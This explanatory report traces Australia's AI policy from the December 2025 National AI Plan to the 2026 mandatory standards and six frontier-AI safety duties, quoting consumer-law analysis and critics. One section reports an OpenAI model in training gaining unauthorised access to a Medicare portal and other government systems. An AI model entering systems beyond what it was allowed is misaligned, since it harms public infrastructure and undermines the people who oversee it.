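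The union federation also welcomed the AI Safety Institute. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute*, Joseph Mitchell called it "an important first step", and the federation expected the institute's guidance to ensure that developers explained how their technology works and what safeguards it has. Guidance cannot compel developers to do this, though the AI Act and regulator that the ACTU had sought earlier in the year might have.

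The main complaint about the institute was its lack of powers. David Shoebridge, the Greens' spokesperson on digital rights, called it "another toothless tiger" in Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed*. Simon Kriss, who runs the local developer Sovereign Australia AI, supported the government's decision on regulation but used the same phrase to describe what the institute would become if Australia bought all its AI from overseas. In the Scimex collection, David Tuffley found no clear lines of regulatory power, and Raffaele Ciriello said the institute's advice would have to feed into a framework with "real teeth".

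### A faulty vacuum cleaner

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) illustrates how existing law handles an ordinary harm with the example of a consumer who buys a vacuum cleaner that uses AI to obey voice commands. Soon afterwards, the vacuum cleaner fails to change direction and hits and damages a piece of furniture.

The Australian Consumer Law guarantees that goods are of acceptable quality, which includes being safe, durable and free from defects. Someone who buys an AI-powered vacuum cleaner, for example, would have to show that it fell short of this standard, but would not have to find the faulty code or explain why the AI failed. The buyer can go back to the shop. If the failure is minor, the shop chooses whether to repair the machine, replace it or refund the price. If the failure is major, such as when the machine is unsafe, the buyer can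 choose a refund or a replacement, or keep the machine and claim the drop in value. The shop can recover its costs from a manufacturer at fault. If the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer is treated as the manufacturer.

Getting compensation for the furniture is harder, because the buyer has to prove that the malfunction caused the damage. If the machine had injured someone, that person could also sue the manufacturer over a safety defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. But a software update can introduce a defect into an AI product later, and the Australian Treasury accepted that this defence might need a technical amendment. The manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time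 of supply, but not simply because it was unaware of the defect.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the law against systemic misconduct nationally, and state and territory agencies deal with businesses in their own areas. These regulators can issue warnings and infringement notices, accept binding undertakings or go to court. But the buyer of a single damaged sofa would usually have to pursue the claim themselves. The government was still working on reforms that would let regulators sue businesses for refusing a remedy the law requires.

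Consumers who have a right to a remedy do not always get one. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, 31 per cent of consumers who had recently had a problem and taken action had not yet resolved it. A third of those who had resolved it were dissatisfied with the outcome, so fewer than half of the total were satisfied. The survey covered consumer problems generally, and opaque AI could make evidence harder to obtain. A draft European Union directive would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault caused an AI system's failure. The Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed such a rule.

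The law is less certain for chatbots than for physical products such as vacuum cleaners. The rules on safety defects cover goods but not services, and a court may have to examine each part of a digital product to decide which it is. Claims for psychological harm are also uncertain, because the statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Some legal opinion holds that a claim might still succeed, but no court had applied the safety-defect rules to psychological harm. The plan does not mention the digital duty of care that the government had separately promised, which would require online platforms to prevent harm proactively.

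The review followed the plan's procedure as far as the fourth step. Consultation opened in October 2024, and a year later the Treasury concluded that the law was broadly adequate, with some definitions to clarify. Finding these fairly small gaps had taken about as long as Charlton thought a rule would stay current. The Treasury then passed the findings to federal, state and territory governments to consider. In the plan, the government promised to make the changes "when appropriate".

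### A dangerous model built overseas

If a foreign company released a model that could break into hospital computer systems, and a researcher discovered this before anyone had used it for an attack, nobody could claim compensation because nobody would have suffered a loss.

Consumer law includes some powers that can be used before harm occurs. The responsible minister can order a recall of consumer goods that "will, or may" injure someone, even if the danger is not imminent. But a model that businesses use through an online service may not count as a consumer good. The Australian Treasury also noted that compulsory recalls take a lot of resources and are likely to suit only the most serious cases. A recall would not retrieve copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

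The minister can also set mandatory safety standards for the design and testing of consumer goods, but not for most services. One submission to the review suggested using this power to give the Voluntary AI Safety Standard legal force. Most respondents did not support mandatory standards for AI products at that point, and the Treasury found no evidence to justify them.

A court can issue an injunction against conduct that would breach the consumer law, but a risk to people's safety is not necessarily a breach. Since 2022 the ACCC has had explicit power to serve certain notices overseas, and a party no longer needs permission to serve papers abroad when it starts Federal Court proceedings against a foreign company. These changes make it easier to act against foreign companies, but they don't help if the company has broken no Australian law.

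The plan's second step is also difficult here, because no regulator had general responsibility for upstream risks. The Department of Home Affairs led national security policy on AI and coordinated a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology. The department's security framework set requirements for approving AI systems in many federal agencies, which could help keep a dangerous model out of government. The AISI could test the model if it had access, and it could warn ministers and hospitals, but it could not make the developer fix the problem.

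In this case, the government could issue warnings, use persuasion, or turn to a recall power designed for household products. Security agencies may have had other options, since the plan does not cover their separate arrangements for AI. The guardrails proposed in 2024 would have required developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities before release. Failing to test would have been a breach, though Australia would still have needed a way to enforce the duty against an overseas company.

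### The dispute over dropping the guardrails

Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* noted that the plan's reliance on existing law reduced compliance work, although companies would still need to govern their use of AI responsibly. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* said the light-touch approach seemed designed to speed up investment and innovation. DIGI, which represents Meta, Google and TikTok among others, told Cyber Daily that the plan brought clarity. Emmanuelle Walkowiak, a labour economist at RMIT University, argued in the Scimex collection that the plan let firms experiment before the government set rules for a technology whose effects on work are still unclear.

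Critics replied that fewer rules do not necessarily mean more certainty. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* pointed out that the plan gives no specific guidance on how privacy, discrimination and consumer law apply to many business uses of AI. Malcolm Thatcher, a digital risk specialist, said the government had "dropped the ball". The plan reduces paperwork, but companies still have to work out what each existing law requires of their AI systems, and the promised guidance would have to make that easier.

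Several academics supported the approach because it avoided duplicating existing law. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School told Scimex that building on existing frameworks helps avoid both gaps and overlaps. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist at the University of Adelaide, said that strengthening existing governance is often the quickest way to protect people. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia doubted that Parliament could define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. This difficulty of definition is a serious problem for a general AI law, but much less of one for a duty limited to particular high-risk uses.

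The approach depends, however, on governments amending the laws they review. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed it in principle but saw "very little political appetite" for changing laws. He noted that the Treasury had consulted in 2024 on competition rules that could restrain powerful AI providers in advance, but had not published the submissions. Goldenfein and colleagues listed a backlog of reforms to privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated government decisions. Reform of automated decisions had become urgent after Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed welfare debts from people.

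Because the government chose to rely on existing law, it had particular reason to find out where that law falls short. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, praised it for committing to start with an audit of existing law. But the plan lists separate reviews and continuing assessments, with no single audit. The conservative opposition, which welcomed the rejection of an AI Act, criticised the lack of a single audit. O’Brien and colleagues noted that in August 2025 Treasurer Jim Chalmers had promised a dedicated gap analysis.

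Another argument for the plan was that existing regulators know their own industries. A medical regulator, for example, is better placed than a new AI agency to judge software that reads scans. Digital Rights Watch responded that regulators needed the money and powers to step in before serious harm occurred, and it also wanted separate AI legislation. Ciriello made a similar point about the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. The Treasury had found that the ACCC did not need new legal powers to deal with AI, but that finding covered only one regulator and did not address its staff or budget. The plan promises no new money for existing regulators under Actions 7 to 9.

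The sharpest disagreement was over duties on developers. Toby Walsh asked why the government would let technology companies regulate themselves when it did not let drug companies do so. Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney warned that fixing a complex AI system after release could be extremely costly or impossible. The lawyer Zahrai (2025) objected in *Australia's National AI Plan looks good on paper* that the plan contained no new binding duties or clear enforcement powers. In *EFA condemns Government's opportunity first AI plan*, Electronic Frontiers Australia called for a framework modelled on the EU's AI Act.

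Charlton's argument about outdated rules counts against detailed technical requirements, but a general duty to test a model and report dangers can last much longer. The Treasury, for example, credited the consumer law's broad principles with keeping it useful as technology changed. It is harder to dismiss Chitizadeh's own caveat that Australia cannot make AI safe alone, and that countries that act responsibly may bear costs while others profit.

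Labor was divided over whether Australia needed an AI Act. Husic, by then a backbencher, kept calling for one, and Startup Daily reported his worry that Australia would go without "something that is solid and uniform". *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* quoted him calling the alternative a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach". It also quoted the Labor senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, saying she was "trenchantly opposed" to his model because it would hold back a local industry. Shoebridge said the plan "betrays us all by abandoning AI guardrails". When the government announced mandatory standards in July 2026, an interviewer asked Ayres whether Husic had been right, and Ayres replied by describing the new rules for data centres.

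Goldenfein and colleagues wrote that more than 75 per cent of Australians want AI regulation, but their article does not describe the sample or give the wording of the question. Someone who wants AI regulated might be satisfied with firm enforcement of consumer and privacy law, so the figure does not show how many people wanted an AI Act.

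## From existing laws to mandatory rules in 2026

The government followed the plan as written for the first half of 2026. In April it responded to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption. Its response, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), restated the plan's goals and gave "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" as a main way to keep Australians safe. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI. In November he added safety duties for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and a regulator to enforce them.

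### Delivery before the change of course

Ayres had said the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would start work early in 2026. In mid-July the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* still called its establishment "recent". Later that month, Henry Fraser of the QUT School of Law called the recent appointment of its general manager an important milestone for the plan. The general manager was therefore still fairly new when ministers gave the institute a much larger role in November.

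In a speech on setting up the institute, Charlton described near-term harms from AI as familiar work for consumer protection and regulation. With frontier AI, he said, governments would have to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence was undeniable it might be too late to get ahead of them. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's procedure, in which ministers change the law after regulators or the AISI have found a gap. Charlton was describing the institute's purpose and did not propose new law, but his reasoning supports duties that apply before anyone has been harmed.

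The government published its expectations for large AI data centres in March 2026. They covered operators' power and water use but were not legally binding. Four months later, Albanese said he would strengthen them through legislation, according to SBS.

### The speech of 15 July

Albanese announced the change in a speech in Sydney. The new Australian Standards for AI would be mandatory and cover the economic, social, national security and environmental aspects of the technology in one framework. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called this a reversal and concluded that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation. The specific commitments it listed, however, were about data centres and copyright, and safety duties for model developers came later.

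Operators of large data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supplies, including renewable energy, without passing the cost on to consumers
- be net generators of energy, so that they add more to the supply than they use
- pay for their grid connections and for any extra water infrastructure they need
- use as little water as they can and be as energy-efficient as possible.

Underwriting a power supply usually means guaranteeing its income, for example by agreeing to buy the electricity for many years, so that someone can finance a new wind or solar farm. Requiring this goes well beyond the plan's "encouraging best practice" and directly addresses the forecast price rises. How well the rule works will depend on its details. If it counts energy over a whole year, an operator could meet it with solar farms that produce a surplus at midday and still draw on coal and gas at night. White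 & Case also identified an issue for contracts, namely how to divide duties between the developer of a data centre and the large technology company that rents it.

The government offered faster approvals in return, whereas in the plan it had only been "exploring" coordinated approvals. Albanese argued that clear rules and a simpler way to verify compliance would "enhance our appeal to international investors", Computer Weekly reported. One critic told SBS that giving priority to data centres would use up capacity that Australia needs to build renewable energy projects and homes. A duty to pay for new power does not resolve that objection, because the data centres and their power stations would still compete for the same builders and electricians.

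The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. Albanese went further and said that companies must not train AI on Australian works unless the artist controls the use, including the price. He called anything less theft. He did not explain how artists would exercise that control, and the Attorney-General was still consulting on it. The promise is broader than existing law in that it applies to any company, whereas Australian copyright law generally does not cover copying that a developer does overseas.

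The Office of AI opened on the day of the speech. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes its job as coordinating agencies to "design and legislate" the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia", with strong copyright protections. The office was to work closely with Ayres, Charlton and the industry department, which had written the plan, but the Prime Minister's department now led the design of the rules.

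Opposition Leader Angus Taylor told SBS that the office would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder AI adoption. Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no statutory powers and called it "a single door in his office". Shoebridge was right that a unit inside a department cannot fine anyone, so the office's influence would come through the legislation it helped to write.

### Consumer priorities and the September consultation

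On 20 July a group of ministers published a list of AI safety priorities for consumers. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* and Fraser described five areas:

1. A digital duty of care, led by the Minister for Communications, would make companies responsible for building safety into their products.
2. The government would consult on a second round of privacy reforms.
3. Ministers would look at the safe use of AI in workplaces.
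4. Consumer policy would deal with risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to decide what each customer pays, and AI agents that shop on a person's behalf.
5. A new framework would regulate automated decisions by government, the problem that the Robodebt scheme had made urgent.

In their joint release, the ministers said these priorities would deliver the National AI Plan and speed up work already in progress. That description is fair, because most of the five areas were on the backlog of reforms that Goldenfein and colleagues had listed in December, and the government's approach was still to update the law field by field.

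According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, by governance adviser Neely (2026), the government had released draft privacy and digital duty of care bills by late November. Neely also pointed to a rule, effective 10 December 2026, that will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Human review of the program's output does not exempt them. The 2024 guardrails would have gone further by requiring organisations to tell people when AI made or informed a decision about them. Under the privacy rule, a rejected loan applicant may have to read the lender's privacy policy to learn that it uses a program in such decisions.

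In September the government opened consultation on the first proposals for the Australian Standards for AI. Neely reported that they covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. A data centre that drew 30 megawatts continuously would use about 0.26 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a fifteenth of the electricity all data centres drew from the main grid in 2024. The threshold would therefore exclude small server rooms but cover far more than the few largest projects. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) listed the consultation's subjects as power use, water efficiency, effects on the grid and frontier model safety.

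### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model still in training gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with statistics from Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and Reuters, reports that four government systems were involved. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. It sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

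The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the model had not obtained anyone's personal details. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the information taken had since become public. Ministers were angry that OpenAI's model had entered government systems and that the company had taken weeks to report it. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

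Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also examined the government's handling of the breach, using emails and text messages that revealed delays within government. A law requiring companies to report quickly would not fix those delays.

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, but the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident, and it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. An overseas developer's model had behaved dangerously before its release. This exposed the main weakness of the plan's approach, which was that no existing regulator had general responsibility for how developers build and contain their models.

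Albanese had announced the mandatory standards two months before OpenAI told the government about the incident, so the incident did not start the move towards binding rules, but it made frontier safety much more prominent in them. On 25 September The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws due to start in 2027 might require AI companies to report security breaches.

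### The rapid review

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with the Office of AI, the AISI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Services Australia (which runs the portal) and the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency). On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all.

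Much of the published wording is cautious. One recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Another suggests legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyber incident, and the review identified this as a possible template. Such protection could bring earlier warnings, but if badly drafted it might also make it harder to penalise a company for what it disclosed.

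The review also asked departments to consider options for criminal law reform. One is criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This offence would focus on the developer's precautions rather than on criminal intent in software. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued that a company should never be able to say it "didn't know the computer was loaded". Accepting these recommendations commits the government to examining the options, but it has not promised to create either offence.

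The full report remains secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Defence Minister Richard Marles said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his assessment, and the public evidence is less reassuring. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government had to take several websites offline in October for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

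### Six duties and a regulator

Albanese announced the frontier AI rules on the day he published the recommendations. Companies would have to:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents.
4. Allow independent evaluation of their models.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, which set out how a company manages these risks.
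6. Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with what Albanese called "significant penalties", but the government did not give amounts. The AISI would carry out the independent assessments. The plan had given it no power to demand access to a model, but under the new arrangement the regulator could punish a refusal to allow testing as a breach.

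Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to ABC News, the government defines frontier AI as only the most advanced models at any given time. This is much narrower than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every general-purpose model, and it answers the Productivity Commission's best argument against the guardrails. The definition is still too imprecise for a statute, because a company needs to know whether its model is covered before it starts training. The duties may also be hard to apply to a foreign developer that has no Australian business but releases a model for anyone to download.

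When an interviewer asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the new rules, he did not answer directly. Under the announced wording, a delay from August to mid-September would be hard to describe as rapid notification. Parliament or the regulator would need to define "rapidly" in hours or days before anyone could enforce the requirement.

Toby Walsh, who had asked in December why technology companies should regulate themselves, wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. He argued that these companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A penalty set as a share of worldwide revenue would partly meet that objection, but the company and its shareholders would still pay it, rather than the executives.

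The Australian Computer Society was more concerned about who would do the work. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" and called for clear requirements on the skills of anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. The question is pressing for the AISI because its funding averages about $7.5 million a year, which the government set when the institute's role was research and advice.

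According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government presented the rules as good for business because they would build trust and attract investment. Albanese also called Australia a "first mover", although the European Union's AI Act had already set requirements for general-purpose models in 2024.

### What changed and what still rests on existing law

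The table compares the plan with the government's position at the end of November 2026.

| Issue | Plan of December 2025 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from how developers build models | Research and advice by the AISI | Proposed duty to identify and manage serious risks |
| Access to models for testing | No power for the AISI to demand it | Proposed duty to allow independent evaluation |
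| Safety incidents | No new duty to report | Proposed rapid notification to the government |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators, each in its own field | A new regulator for frontier AI; existing regulators elsewhere |
| Data centres | National principles, still to be written | Proposed legal duties on power, grid costs and water |
| Copyright | Existing law, with no text and data mining exception | The same, with a promise that artists will control use and price |
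| Privacy and online safety | Reforms pending | Draft bills released |
| Businesses that use AI | Existing law and voluntary guidance | Largely the same, with a new privacy disclosure rule from 10 December |
| AI at work | Consultation and analysis of workplace law | Named as a priority in July |

The government reversed its position on upstream risks, which are risks in the model itself. In 2025 it had argued that rules would soon be out of date. The sixth duty would address this objection by letting the government update the detailed standards while the general duties stayed in place.

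The plan's approach still mostly applies to downstream harms to the people AI affects. If recruitment software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the six duties would not help the applicant directly unless the fault lay in a frontier model, and even then the duties are owed to the public through a regulator. The 2024 guardrails would have let the applicant complain and contest the decision. In 2026 the applicant still depends on discrimination, privacy and workplace law.

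### Where the legislation stands

By late November 2026, neither the Australian Standards for AI nor the six duties were law. CommBank's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026), published on the day of the July speech, said the standards would pass by early 2027. White & Case understood that the government would only introduce the legislation then, which could delay passage by several months because a bill must pass both houses of Parliament. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) also described the speech as foreshadowing a future framework.

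The November reports point to the later timetable. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, said the frontier duties would be part of legislation the government planned to introduce in 2027, while EconoTimes reported that the government had not set a date. On 25 November Neely still gave early 2027 as the target for legislating the standards. Until a bill passes, OpenAI and other frontier developers have no duty under these proposals to report an incident like the one in June.
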